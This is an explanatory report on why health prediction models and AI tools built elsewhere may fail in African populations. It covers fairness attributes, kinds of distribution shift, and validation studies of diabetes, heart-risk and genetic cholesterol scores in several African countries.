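American researchers usually check a health model for bias by race, as Obermeyer and colleagues did. Asiedu, Dieng and colleagues (2024), in *The Case for Globalizing Fairness*, argue that this approach often suits African countries poorly. Most Africans are Black, and a check by race can't find a gap if everyone falls into one category. Africans are also more likely to identify by nationality or ethnic group than by race, and health surveys there seldom ask about race. Race still matters in some places, including South Africa.

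They propose a wider set of comparisons:

| Level | Lines of disadvantage |
|---|---|
| Between countries | Colonial history, national income, country of origin or residence, official language |
| Within a country, usually recorded already | Urban or rural home, education, socio-economic status, age, gender, disability, ethnic language |
| Within a country, seldom recorded | Race, ethnicity, religion, skin tone, sexual orientation |

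Some information missing from records would be dangerous to collect. Thirty-two African countries criminalise homosexuality, by the paper's count, so a clinic that recorded sexual orientation to test a model for fairness could expose its patients to prosecution. Recording ethnicity is less dangerous in most places, but the data are hard to use because the continent has more than 3,000 ethnic groups and a single clinic may have only a few patients from some of them.

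The team surveyed 57 experts and 672 members of the public in South Africa, Kenya, Nigeria, Ghana and Rwanda. Most experts thought each of these factors was likely to affect how well AI worked for Africans, and education, national income, language, rural location and race ranked highest. Most of the public respondents did not expect AI tools to work differently for them. But the public sample included only people who had finished secondary school, read complex English very well and had heard of AI, so it left out many of the people who could be harmed most. The study collected opinions and did not measure the performance of any model.

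*Globalizing Fairness Attributes in Machine Learning* (Asiedu, Dieng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the proposal, adds medical differences to the list. For example, the cervix of a woman with HIV may look different in a screening image, which matters more where HIV is common. The paper also warns that a model that works equally well for every racial group in the United States may not do so elsewhere, because the causes of disparities may differ.

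## Why can a model that works in one country fail in another?

A health model learns from the people in its training data, and few of those people live in Africa. Where diseases, clinics or records differ from those in the training data, the model can rank patients in the wrong order, estimate their risks wrongly, or both, depending on what differs.

### Where the data come from

A 2022 review of 7,314 clinical AI studies found that 71% of the datasets came from ten high-income countries and 41% from the United States alone, according to *From Data Poverty to Data Sovereignty*. *State of abdominal CT datasets* found that about three-quarters of the public collections of abdominal CT scans come from the United States, Canada and Europe. *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness* (2025) found African data in only 1.0% of the tasks in competitions for image-reading software.

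*Machine Learning for Live-Birth Prediction After IVF/ICSI From Structured Clinical Data* (Shahzad, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 48 studies of models that predict whether fertility treatment will lead to a birth. Of these, 26 came from China, six from the United Kingdom and the rest from 13 other countries, none of them in Africa.

Gutiérrez Jiménez and Márquez Díaz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Neonatal and Perinatal Mortality Prevention*, reviewed 46 studies of models that predict deaths around birth. They write in their discussion that 69.6% of the studies used European or North American data, but that is the share whose authors worked there. By their own count, 21 datasets came from Asia, seven from Africa, six each from Europe and North America, five from South America and one from Central America, so Europe and North America supplied 26%. Only one of the 46 studies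 came from an African institution, so in this field families in poorer countries often supply the records while researchers in richer ones choose the inputs and the label.

Testing is as uneven across countries as training. Africa has almost a fifth of the world's people but 2.2% of the 8,532 registered trials counted in *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* (Chen, Li and Lin, 2026) covers 171 studies of AI tools already in clinical use. High-income and upper-middle-income countries supplied 95.1% of the patient groups, and low-income countries supplied none. Even a model with "international validation" may have been tested only in wealthy health systems. *AI for Poststroke Epilepsy* describes a score for the risk of epilepsy after a stroke that researchers tested in the United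 States, Hong Kong and Japan.

### Four kinds of distribution shift

A model from a distant country can still work if the differences between the two places don't affect its predictions. A distribution shift is a difference between the population a model was trained on and the population it is used in. The classification below adapts one from *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019).

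| What differs | Example | Ranking | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patients | A heart-risk model moves from general practice to a diabetes clinic | Changes, often for the worse | Holds, if the model is right for each kind of patient |
| How common the disease is | A tuberculosis model moves from a hospital to mass screening | Holds | Fails |
| The link between input and outcome | Difficult labour is more dangerous where nobody can resuscitate the baby | Usually suffers | Fails |
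| Instruments or record-keeping | A model that learned from new scanners meets old ones | Often suffers | Usually fails |

*A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) explains that the first two rows are opposites because of the direction of cause and effect. A prognosis usually predicts a future illness from its causes, such as age and cholesterol, while a diagnosis infers a disease from its effects, such as a fever or a shadow on an X-ray.

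### Different patients

If people of a certain age, cholesterol level and blood sugar have a 20% risk of heart disease wherever they are treated, a model that correctly predicts 20% for them will stay correct however many of them a clinic sees. But how well it ranks patients by risk depends on the mix of patients.

In an invented example, a general practice has 500 patients with a 2% risk and 500 with a 20% risk, and a model predicts both risks correctly. Its C-statistic is 0.73. In a diabetes clinic where 100 patients have a 2% risk and 900 have a 20% risk, the same model has a C-statistic of 0.55, barely better than chance, although every predicted risk is still correct and the E/O ratio is still 1. The C-statistic is lower because the clinic's patients are more alike, which makes them harder to rank by risk.

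A fertility treatment model described by Shahzad and colleagues also performed differently between patient groups, with an AUC of 0.628 among women with polycystic ovary syndrome and 0.799 among women with endometriosis.

A model stays calibrated in a new population only under two conditions. Its training data must include people like the new patients, because, as Castro and colleagues warn, nothing guarantees its performance on kinds of patient missing from that data. Its inputs must also capture whatever makes the two populations' risks differ. The European heart score failed to meet this second condition in the poorest parts of Scotland because it ignored deprivation. A heart-risk model with no input for HIV, which raises the risk of heart disease, could fail in the same way in southern Africa.

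### Different disease frequency

If tuberculosis produces the same cough and the same X-ray shadows everywhere, a diagnostic model will have the same sensitivity and specificity everywhere. What changes is the meaning of a positive result, because that depends on prevalence, the share of people who have the disease:

chance that a flagged person is ill = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

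The top line is the share of people who are ill and flagged. The bottom line adds those who are well but flagged by mistake. With a sensitivity and specificity of 90% and a prevalence of 10%, the chance is 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.09), or 50%. At a prevalence of 1%, it is 0.009 ÷ (0.009 + 0.099), or about 8%. For every 1,000 people tested:

| Prevalence | Ill and flagged | Well but flagged | Chance that a flagged person is ill |
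|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 270 | 70 | 79% |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8% |

Suppose developers build this model where the prevalence is 10%. It will assign a risk of 50% to people it flags and about 1.2% to everyone else. Where the prevalence is 1%, it will predict 65 cases per 1,000 people when only 10 occur, an E/O ratio of 6.5. Where the prevalence is 30%, it will predict 178 cases per 1,000 when 300 occur, a ratio of 0.59. The C-statistic is the same in all three places. For every 1,000 people assessed, a health service in the low-prevalence area would run 108 follow-up tests to find nine patients, and one in the high-prevalence area would tell many sick people that their risk was modest.

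In practice, Van Amsterdam notes, the sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic models do vary with prevalence in systematic reviews, partly because many of these models also use risk factors such as age, which the disease does not cause. The severity of disease can also differ between settings. Where patients arrive late, as children from distant villages did at the Tanzanian hospital, their disease may be more advanced and easier to detect.

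Van Amsterdam tested the theory on 1,170 validations of 342 heart-disease models. As the theory predicts, the change in AUC between the original study and the later test varied about eight times as much for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones. But only 16 of the validations concerned diagnostic models. The data also had no usable figures on calibration, so the half of the theory that deals with calibration remains untested.

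The theory also implies that if a validation study finds no change in a model's ranking or calibration in a new place, the most likely reason is that the patients there closely resemble the original ones. Such a result is therefore weak evidence that the model will work where patients differ.

### A different link between input and outcome

The same facts about a patient can lead to different outcomes in different places. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) ranks a change in the link between inputs and outcomes as the most severe kind of shift. In newborn care, for example, Gutiérrez Jiménez and Márquez Díaz note that infection, lack of oxygen at birth and prematurity cause a disproportionate share of newborn deaths in sub-Saharan Africa, where many births have no skilled attendant. The risks of death below are invented.

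| Newborn | Hospital with intensive care | Clinic with nobody trained in resuscitation |
|---|---|---|
| Born early, weighing 1.8 kg | 4% | 10% |
| Normal weight, after a long obstructed labour | 1% | 15% |

A model trained on the hospital's data would underestimate the risk to both babies at the clinic and rank the wrong baby as higher risk. Multiplying all its predictions by a constant could correct the average risk but would leave the babies in the wrong order.

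HIV infection may change how patient data relate to tuberculosis treatment outcomes, because it alters the immune response and adds drugs with their own side effects. Kamulegeya, Nabatanzi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 34 studies in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-based prediction of tuberculosis treatment failure*. Models had a pooled AUC of 0.748 in studies that included people with HIV and 0.924 in studies that excluded them. The gap is uncertain because the higher figure comes from four studies and could plausibly be as low as 0.70, and the difference was no longer statistically significant after the team adjusted for factors such as publication year and sample size. The studies also tested different models, so the gap doesn't measure how much accuracy one model would lose if a clinic with many HIV patients adopted it.

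The outcome a model predicts can be defined differently from place to place. In 11 of the 34 studies, "treatment failure" meant that bacteria were still present after five months or at the end of treatment. In seven, it could also mean death, relapse or dropping out of care, and four gave no definition. A man who stops collecting his drugs after three months counts as a treatment failure under the broader definition but may not under the narrower one. Kamulegeya and colleagues point out that drug resistance matters most when a model predicts bacteriological failure, while social circumstances matter most when it predicts dropping out. Moving a model between countries with different definitions therefore changes which inputs should matter.

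### Different instruments and records

Castro and colleagues describe a brain-scan model that is trained on images from a powerful research scanner, with a magnetic field of 3 tesla, and then used in hospitals with ordinary 1.5-tesla machines. The images would differ even if the patients were identical.

The damage from measurement errors depends on their pattern. If every blood pressure cuff in a clinic reads five points too high, all the patients' scores rise, which worsens calibration but leaves their ranking nearly the same. If only half the cuffs are faulty, a patient's rank depends partly on which cuff the nurse used, so ranking suffers too.

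Records can also differ from place to place. According to Gutiérrez Jiménez and Márquez Díaz, newborn records commonly lack 20% to 35% of the values for items such as mothers' laboratory results, and the gaps are worse in poorer settings. A model trained on data from a well-equipped hospital may learn that a missing blood test is a good sign, because doctors there skip the test when they see no need for it. In a clinic without a laboratory, the test is missing however sick the patient is. Hospitals also use different coding systems, some of which define "neonatal death" differently.

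### Failure within one country

All of these shifts can happen within one country. In *When Validation Fails*, Azam and Singh (2025) trained a model to predict the average blood pressure of intensive care patients from the rest of their records. They used 7,167 stays from a Boston hospital's database and tested the model on 1,060 patients from a second database covering many other American hospitals.

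They measured performance with R-squared, the share of the variation in blood pressure that a model explains. A perfect model scores 1, a model that does no better than predicting the average for everyone scores 0, and a model that does worse than that has a negative score.

| Version of the model (systolic pressure) | Boston data | Second database |
|---|---|---|
| 22 inputs, with estimates for missing ones | 0.248 | −0.024 |
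| 16 inputs that both databases recorded | 0.214 | −0.115 |

The 16-input version is the better test because gaps in the second database can't explain its failure. It used basic facts such as age, heart rate, temperature and blood sodium. Dropping six inputs did not clearly make the model worse. R-squared fell, but the typical error in the second database was also smaller, at 17.3 points against 18.7 for the full version, so the two tests must have covered patients with a different spread of blood pressures. It is safer to conclude that neither version was useful there. The model was already weak in Boston, where it explained less than a quarter of the variation.

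The cause is uncertain. Azam and Singh measured the largest difference between the databases in how often staff recorded vital signs, but their measure depends on each input's units, so comparisons between inputs are unreliable. Recording frequency was also not one of that version's 16 inputs, so it could have affected the model only indirectly. For example, a nurse who takes readings every hour will record a different average heart rate from one who takes them only when a patient looks unwell.

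Recalibration raised R-squared to just 0.024. But the researchers had fitted the correction to Boston data, so the result does not show how well a correction fitted to local patients would have worked.

Other models lose less performance in a new setting. Shahzad and colleagues describe two Chinese fertility models that researchers tested at a second hospital. One model's AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.69, halving its advantage over chance, while the other's fell only from 0.731 to 0.719. Across seven studies that tested a model on both its original data and data from another hospital or a later period, the average fall was 0.04, and the uncertainty range included no fall.

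Among tools already in use, Chen and colleagues found an average accuracy of 82.9% in the city or country where developers had built them and 74.1% elsewhere. Human practitioners scored 77.3% and 76.3% on the same cases. The two groups of studies covered different tools and diseases, so the nine-point gap is only a rough guide to how much accuracy a tool loses when it is used elsewhere. Only 12 of the 48 fertility studies and eight of the 34 tuberculosis studies tested a model on another site, period or group of patients, so most developers don't know how much accuracy their models would lose.

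### Why "African data" is not a single remedy

*Themed Challenges to Solve Data Scarcity in Africa* (2025) argues that the lack of representative datasets limits how well AI tools work in Africa, and proposes open competitions to encourage local data collection. It also notes that Africa has the highest genetic diversity in the world, which matters especially for genetic risk scores. This diversity makes African data valuable, but it also means that data from one African population may not represent another well.

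Disease frequency varies widely across Africa. About a quarter of adults in Eswatini have HIV, compared with well under 1% in Senegal, which is closer to western Europe than to Eswatini. If a screening model had a sensitivity and specificity of 90% in both countries, a flagged adult would have a 75% chance of having HIV in Eswatini and about a 3% chance in Senegal. A training set with equal numbers of people from each country would have a prevalence of about 13%. A model calibrated to that figure would predict too few cases in Eswatini and too many in Senegal, unless it could distinguish the two countries.

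Living standards vary widely too, as the gap in household wealth between Gabon and Ethiopia showed.

A dataset labelled "African" may also come from very few places. Tanzania supplied three of the seven African datasets in the review of newborn deaths. For a Nigerian hospital considering a model built elsewhere, knowing that the training patients were African is less useful than knowing how common the disease was among them, what equipment their clinics had and how staff recorded the outcome. A model from a district hospital in India might suit the Nigerian hospital better than one from a private clinic in Johannesburg.

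## How well do risk scores built elsewhere predict illness in African populations?

When researchers tested four diabetes risk scores on Black South Africans, an Indian score came closest to predicting the right number of cases, while one built with data from Tanzania, Senegal and Guinea predicted about one case for every seven that blood tests found. Most of the scores still ranked people by risk reasonably well. Heart-risk scores are harder to judge because few African studies have followed people long enough to see who has a heart attack or stroke. A genetic score that works in one African population can fail almost completely in another.

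### Four diabetes scores in South Africa

A diabetes screening score helps a clinic decide who needs a blood test. The clinic can collect most of the inputs with only a tape measure, a blood pressure cuff and a few questions. Such scores could be useful in South Africa, where an estimated 45% of people with type 2 diabetes are undiagnosed.

Royce et al. (2024) tested four scores on 937 Tswana-speaking adults from rural and urban parts of North West province, none of whom took diabetes drugs. Of these adults, 14% had diabetes as defined by fasting glucose (blood sugar after a night without food), and 26% had it as defined by HbA1c, which reflects average blood sugar over two to three months. They then recalibrated each score, shifting all its predictions by the same amount to fit the local rate of diabetes. In the table, each pair of E/O ratios (expected cases divided by observed cases) gives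 the values before and after recalibration.

| Score | Origin | C-statistic, glucose | E/O, glucose | C-statistic, HbA1c | E/O, HbA1c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| African Diabetes Risk Score | Tanzania, Senegal, Guinea | 0.77 | 0.15 → 1.01 | 0.79 | 0.08 → 0.84 |
| Simplified FINDRISC | Finland | 0.69 | 0.24 → 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.13 → 0.81 |
| American Diabetes Association score | United States | 0.75 | 6.40 → 2.76 | 0.78 | 3.35 → 1.93 |
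| Indian Risk Score | India | 0.74 | 0.70 → 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.37 → 0.96 |

The African score ranked people at least as well as any of the others, but gave the average participant a risk of about 2% when 14% had diabetes. A clinic that tested only people with a predicted risk above 10% would have tested few of them. The cut-off that worked best in this group was 1%, which no clinic would have guessed. With that cut-off, sensitivity was 87% and specificity 55%. Among 1,000 similar adults, 140 of them with diabetes, the clinic would test about 509 and find 122 of the 140. Testing 509 people at random would find about 71. (The paper's abstract says the score can identify up to 79% of cases, which appears to mistake its C-statistic of 0.79 for a sensitivity.)

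Royce et al. suggest that recalibration changed the Indian score least because undiagnosed diabetes was about as common in its original population as in North West province. By the same reasoning, the African score probably underestimated so badly because undiagnosed diabetes was much rarer among the Tanzanians, Senegalese and Guineans whose data went into it. Earlier tests in Cape Town and rural KwaZulu-Natal found that the African score performed well, so its ranking of patients seems to hold up across South Africa.

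The American score's ratio of 6.40 implies an average predicted risk of about 75% or more. Royce et al. attribute this to a higher baseline risk in the American population, but no country has a rate of undiagnosed diabetes close to that. An error in converting the score into a probability seems more likely, so the result is poor evidence that American scores overestimate diabetes in Africans. Even after recalibration, the score predicted almost three times too many cases, because Royce et al. calculated the shift from the average prediction, a shortcut that undercorrects when many predictions are close to 100%.

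### Errors that remained after recalibration

After recalibration, the Finnish score's ratio of predicted to observed cases for fasting glucose was 0.96 overall, but 0.43 for men and 1.16 for women. The African score did better, with 0.86 for men and 1.06 for women. Only 30 of the 100 cases were men, so these figures are rough.

One of the Finnish score's inputs may help explain the gap. It records whether a person takes blood pressure medicine, not whether their blood pressure is high, so it treats people with untreated high blood pressure as healthy. *Comparative performance of pooled cohort equations and Framingham risk scores* (Wekesah, Mutua and colleagues, 2020) found raised blood pressure in about 20% of both men and women in a Nairobi slum, but 18% of the women had received treatment for high blood pressure, compared with 7% of the men. If the pattern is similar in North West province,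 the Finnish score will miss a warning sign in many men. The input partly measures access to care, as do the records of people who rarely reach a clinic.

Royce et al. recommend the African score for screening Black South Africans, mainly because it requires only age, waist size and blood pressure. The American and Indian scores also require family history, which was missing for almost 40% of participants, so the team could test those two scores on only about 420 people. Of these, 49 had diabetes by fasting glucose, about half the 100 cases that Royce et al. cite as the minimum for a reliable validation. The recommendation is sensible, but a clinic would have to recalibrate the score before using the risk percentages it gives.

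The study's design probably makes all four scores look better at identifying people with diabetes than they are. The team collected data in 2005, 2010 and 2015. For people with diabetes, they used measurements from the round in which the disease first appeared, and for everyone else they used those from 2005. Suppose two women were both 50 in 2005. One stays healthy and is recorded as 50, while the other has diabetes in 2015 and is recorded as 60. Every score counts age as a risk, so the second woman's score is higher partly because she was measured ten years later, whether or not the two differed in 2005. The study also adds together cases from all three rounds, although the scores estimate who has diabetes at the time of measurement, and this probably accounts for some of the African score's shortfall.

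The choice of blood test mattered as much as the choice of score. Using HbA1c almost doubled the number of cases, which roughly halved the ratio of predicted to observed cases for the three scores that predicted too few. It is unclear which test is right, because iron deficiency and some inherited blood conditions can make HbA1c misleading, and the study had no glucose tolerance test, the usual standard, for comparison. Royce et al. argue that the underestimates support a lower HbA1c cut-off for people of African descent, but a lower cut-off would produce still more cases in this group and make the underestimates worse.

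### Heart-risk scores compared with each other

To test whether a heart-risk score is accurate, researchers must record people's scores, follow them for years and count the heart attacks and strokes. Several African studies instead apply two or more scores to the same people and measure how often the scores agree. Wekesah and colleagues did this in Nairobi with two versions each of two American tools, the Pooled Cohort Equations and the Framingham score. *Comparative performance of cardiovascular risk prediction models in people living with HIV* (Tahir, Vos and colleagues, 2022) compared general scores with the HIV-specific D:A:D scores in rural Limpopo, South Africa. *Comparison of WHO laboratory-based and non-laboratory-based CVD risk charts* (Hutton-Mensah, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared two World Health Organization charts in Ghana and Nigeria.

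The table shows the range of results across the risk scores in each study. High risk means at least a 20% chance of heart disease or stroke within ten years. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

| People | Share rated high-risk | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,960 adults in a Nairobi slum | 0.4% to 10.3% | 0.05 to 0.64 |
| 735 people with HIV in rural Limpopo | 0.5% to 6.6% | 0.34 to 0.60 |
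| 319 adults with high blood pressure in Ghana and Nigeria | 3.4% to 4.4% | 0.77 |

In Nairobi, the 2013 version of the Pooled Cohort Equations rated 202 people as high-risk. The 2018 version rated 117 of them as low-risk. A clinic's list of patients for treatment would therefore depend heavily on which version it used.

These comparisons cannot show which score to trust. Suppose one score predicts 30 heart attacks and strokes among 1,000 people and another predicts 100. If 60 occur, both scores are wrong, and if 95 occur, the second is nearly right, but researchers have to wait and count them to find out. Scores that agree can also be wrong by the same amount. The two WHO charts gave similar results in Ghana and Nigeria partly because they share most of their inputs. Wekesah and colleagues suspect that the 2013 equations overestimate risk, but they rely on American research because they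 did not record heart attacks or strokes in Nairobi.

Two accurate scores can disagree if they predict different outcomes. The Framingham scores used in Nairobi predicted a set of outcomes that included heart failure and blocked leg arteries, which the Pooled Cohort Equations leave out. In Limpopo, Tahir and colleagues used the 2010 D:A:D score as their reference, but it was developed mostly from data on men in high-income countries. The team also had to replace 61.6% of the blood pressure readings with estimates because the originals came from an unvalidated device.

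The West African study does show how closely two WHO charts agree. One needs a cholesterol test and diabetes status, while the other uses body mass index instead. They agreed well overall, so a clinic without a laboratory would lose little by using the simpler chart, at least for patients like these. But only 23 of the 319 patients had diabetes, and agreement was weak (0.23) among those aged 60 or under, only six of whom had a raised risk on the laboratory chart. The study can't support the researchers' claim that the simpler chart performs better.

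The lack of follow-up data is an old problem. In 2013, *Comparative assessment of absolute cardiovascular disease risk characterization from non-laboratory-based risk assessment* noted that South African surveys had no reliable records of deaths, so researchers could not test how well any score predicted death from heart disease.

### Artery scans and stroke survivors

Mohlele, Ntimana and colleagues (2026) used a quicker test in *Comparison of Framingham risk model, atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease risk model*. They used ultrasound to measure the wall of the carotid artery in the neck, which thickens as fatty deposits build up, and checked whether three scores could identify people in rural Limpopo with thicker walls. The AUCs were 0.57 for Framingham, 0.51 for the American score and 0.56 for ASSIGN, the Scottish score that includes deprivation. All were close to 0.5, the result of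 guessing.

This is weak evidence against the scores. Only 197 people had a scan, so the true AUCs could be as high as about 0.65. The team counted an artery wall of 0.6 mm or more as thickened, though other studies use 0.7 to 0.9 mm, and chose the lower figure partly to get enough cases. As a result, 71% of participants had "thickened" arteries. Those participants were less likely than the others to have high blood pressure (27%, compared with 40%), when one would expect the opposite if the scans were detecting early heart disease. The scores may be poor, or the 0.6 mm cut-off may not separate sick arteries from healthy ones.

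ASSIGN measures deprivation from Scottish postcodes, so the researchers used employment status instead. In rural Limpopo, lacking a formal job may not indicate that someone is especially poor. The study is therefore not a fair test of whether a deprivation measure improves heart-risk prediction in South Africa.

In *The Significance of the WHO/ISH Absolute Cardiovascular Risk Prediction Scores*, Bockarie, Ayisi-Boateng and colleagues (2025) calculated risk scores for 414 people in Ghana with high blood pressure who had survived a stroke in the previous month. They used the charts from the WHO and the International Society of Hypertension that Ghana's national guidelines recommend. On these charts, 76.3% of the survivors were low-risk, with less than a 10% chance of heart disease or stroke in the next ten years.

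Surely a good score would have given these people a high risk? Not necessarily. In this invented population, every predicted risk is correct:

| Group | People | Ten-year risk | Heart attacks and strokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 9,500 | 5% | 475 |
| High-risk | 500 | 30% | 150 |

Of the 625 people who fall ill, 76% come from the low-risk group, because that group is much larger. The Ghanaian figure is therefore compatible with either a perfectly calibrated score or a bad one. Everyone in the study had already had a stroke, so the study didn't measure how many people with the same scores stayed well.

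Doctors may have started treating survivors' blood pressure between the stroke and the measurement, which would lower some of the charts' risk scores. Bockarie and colleagues also suggest that the charts may underestimate risk where smoking is rare. Fewer than 10% of the survivors used tobacco, and a non-smoker with dangerously high blood pressure could still score low.

They propose prevention for whole populations, such as advice on salt and wide distribution of a combined pill, instead of treatment only for people with high scores. This proposal does not depend on the charts being wrong, because if most strokes occur among people at low risk, treating only the high-risk group will miss most of them.

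### Six million people, but few or none in Africa

A far larger study, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, did count heart attacks and strokes. The Chronic Kidney Disease Prognosis Consortium, an international research group, tested PREVENT and SCORE2 in 44 follow-up studies and 18 randomised trials. It tested PREVENT on 6.42 million people, who had 293,737 heart attacks, strokes and other events, and SCORE2 on 5.44 million people, who had 258,086 events. Over an average of 5.1 years, the two scores ranked people by risk about equally well, and their predictions were generally close to the observed rates in every region.

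The regions were North America, Europe, "Asia/other" and a group for trials that ran in several regions, with none for Africa. NYU Langone Health's *New heart disease risk prediction tool validated globally*, a press release from one of the institutions involved, lists follow-up studies from North America, Europe and Asia but none from Africa. Some Africans may have taken part in the multi-region trials, but the 53,002 participants in those trials made up less than 1% of the people in the PREVENT analysis.

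Josef Coresh, the senior author, says in the press release that PREVENT "is a reliable tool that can be used globally". The evidence is strong for North America and Europe, and success elsewhere is more plausible because the score held up in very different health systems. But its average accuracy over several million people would hardly change if PREVENT were wrong by half for a few thousand Africans, so the study can't establish that it works for them.

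An African health service also could not use the same treatment threshold for both PREVENT and SCORE2. *The 2026 ACC/AHA Dyslipidemia Guideline*, a commentary on American and European advice, warns that the two scores' percentages are not interchangeable, because the scores count different outcomes and come from different populations. SCORE2 also has separate versions for four European regions, and a doctor in Ghana or Kenya would have no obvious reason to pick any of them.

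### African participants with recorded heart attacks and strokes

*Prognostic validation of a non-laboratory and a laboratory based cardiovascular disease risk* tested the INTERHEART score on 100,475 people in seven regions, including Africa. The researchers followed participants over time and counted heart attacks, strokes, heart failure, deaths from heart disease, and operations to restore blood flow to the heart. This is the right design for checking a score, but the number of operations depends on access to care. Where few hospitals offer them, fewer people will have one, and a score may seem to overestimate risk.

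The REPRIEVE trial tested a cholesterol-lowering statin in 7,769 people with HIV who had a low to moderate risk of heart disease. It ran in 12 countries, which included Botswana, South Africa, Uganda and Zimbabwe, according to *Cardiovascular Hazards of Abacavir- Versus Tenofovir-Containing Antiretroviral Therapies*. *Performance of the pooled cohort equations and D:A:D risk scores among individuals* (Grinspoon, Zanni and colleagues, 2025) used the trial to test how well the scores in clinical guidelines work for people with HIV around the world.

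MLO's *Tools underestimate cardiovascular event risk in people with HIV* reports that rates in many groups differed from those the Pooled Cohort Equations predicted. The headline's claim of underestimation should not be extended to African patients, because the African participants had very few heart attacks and strokes. *Cardiovascular disease risk in people of African ancestry with HIV* gives their rate as under 2 per 1,000 people a year, or less than 2% over ten years if the rate stayed constant. A score that predicted 4% for such patients would overestimate their risk at least twofold.

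Poor diagnosis is less likely to explain the low rate in this trial than a low rate in ordinary clinic records, because participants had a study visit every four months. But the trial excluded people at high risk, so its figures don't apply to all Africans with HIV.

The statin cut heart attacks and strokes by about 35% in the trial as a whole. If it worked equally well in the African participants, treating 1,000 of them for five years would prevent at most three or four cases, because fewer than ten would occur without it. A health service that relied on a score predicting twice as many cases would expect twice the benefit from the same spending.

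Few clinics in sub-Saharan Africa yet use these scores routinely. Gouws, Araya and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of cardiovascular disease risk prediction scores in Sub-Saharan Africa*, found 34 studies or programmes in ten countries, and several reported little or no use of scores in consultations. Community health workers could calculate the scores accurately after training, but in one South African project only 37% of the people they identified as high-risk then attended a clinic. The most common tool was the 2007 WHO chart, usually in the version that needs a cholesterol test.

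### Genetic scores for cholesterol

A polygenic score predicts a trait, such as cholesterol level, from many small differences in DNA, called variants. A person carries zero, one or two copies of the cholesterol-raising version of each variant. To calculate the score, researchers multiply each number of copies by a weight from a large study and add up the results. If the weights for three variants were 0.10, 0.05 and 0.30, someone with two copies of the first, one of the second and none of the third would score 0.25.

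The weights may not suit another population because many of the variants in a score do not affect cholesterol themselves. They get a weight because people usually inherit them together with a nearby variant that does. Suppose 95% of Europeans with one of these markers also carry the variant that raises cholesterol, but only 40% of people with the marker in an African population do. The marker will then predict cholesterol much less accurately in that population.

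Some important variants are also almost absent in Europe. Choudhury, Brandenburg and colleagues (2022), in *Meta-analysis of sub-Saharan African studies provides insights into genetic architecture of lipid*, studied the DNA of 10,603 adults in the AWI-Gen project, which has sites in Burkina Faso, Ghana, Kenya and South Africa. The variant with the largest effect on LDL, the "bad" cholesterol, cuts short the PCSK9 gene. It is nearly absent in people without African ancestry, so a study of Europeans could not have given it a useful weight.

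Kamiza, Toure and colleagues (2022), in *Transferability of genetic risk scores in African populations*, used weights from a large study of American military veterans to predict cholesterol in two African groups. The table shows how much of the variation in LDL cholesterol each score explained (a perfect score would explain all of it). The last row shows Choudhury and colleagues' best result.

| Source of the weights | People tested | LDL variation explained |
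|---|---|---|
| European-ancestry veterans | 2,598 Zulu people in Durban, South Africa | 1.61% |
| Veterans of several ancestries | The same Zulu group | 6.32% |
| African American veterans | The same Zulu group | 8.14% |
| African American veterans | 6,407 people in rural Uganda | 0.026% |
| 13,115 people in sub-Saharan Africa | 7,103 AWI-Gen participants | 7% |

The ancestry of the people used to derive the weights made a large difference. In the Zulu group, the African American weights explained five times as much variation as the European ones. In AWI-Gen, weights from 13,115 Africans predicted LDL better than weights from 188,577 people in a mainly European study. The European weights did worst for all four blood fats measured, and weights from a mixed American sample did best for HDL and total cholesterol.

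Shared ancestry was not enough to make the score accurate in Uganda. The score explained only 0.026% of the variation in LDL, a correlation of about 0.02 between people's scores and their LDL, so it was useless there. Total cholesterol showed the same pattern, with 6.3% of the variation explained in the Zulu group and 0.045% in Uganda.

Kamiza and colleagues point to differences in how common the variants are and in city and village life. The variants' frequency can't be the whole explanation. The variation that one variant explains is proportional to 2p(1 − p)β², where p is the variant's frequency and β is its effect. If p falls from 10% to 5%, 2p(1 − p) falls by about half, from 0.18 to 0.095. Most of the roughly 300-fold drop from Durban to Uganda must come from something else, such as markers that no longer track the variants that matter, a different diet, or differences in how researchers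 chose and tested the participants.

There is some evidence that the effects of variants also differ between populations. Choudhury and colleagues found that a well-known variant in the APOE gene was almost twice as common in South African groups as in East African ones. Its effect on LDL was similar in most of the groups they compared, but not in the Ugandan one, which was the same research population in which the veterans' weights failed.

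The two groups also differed in ways unrelated to ancestry. Many of the Durban participants came from a hospital study of diabetes, while the Ugandans came from a general survey of 25 neighbouring villages. The 8.14% is probably also a slight overestimate, because Kamiza and colleagues tried many rules for which variants to include and reported the one that worked best.

Even the best result has limited use in a clinic, where a blood test measures cholesterol directly. In the Zulu group, the genetic score identified the tenth of people with the highest total cholesterol with an AUC of 0.64, compared with 0.56 for clinical factors such as age, weight and diabetes. Kamiza and colleagues suggest that scores might instead identify children and young adults who will develop high cholesterol later. Their study did not test this, because it measured cholesterol and collected DNA at the same time.

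Choudhury and colleagues' 7% is a single figure for participants from several countries, so it may also hide differences between places. The score could, for example, explain much more of the variation in Soweto than in Nairobi.

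## How well does image-reading AI work in African clinics?

Heart-risk scores are hard to test in Africa because researchers have to wait years to see who has a heart attack or stroke. Software that reads medical images is easier to check, since a laboratory test or a specialist can usually confirm the disease around the time the image is taken. African health services already use one kind on a large scale, which scores chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis.

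This software, called computer-aided detection (CAD), gives each X-ray a score, usually from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100. People who score above a threshold give a sputum sample for a laboratory test. The World Health Organization (WHO) endorsed CAD in 2021 for people aged 15 and over without naming products, and advises against using one threshold everywhere. South Africa's 33 mobile clinics use the software. Health teams in Zimbabwe use similar technology in mining communities to look for silicosis, a lung disease linked to silica dust, according to an article by Rennie Naidoo on the University of the Witwatersrand's website.

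### Twelve products, one set of X-rays

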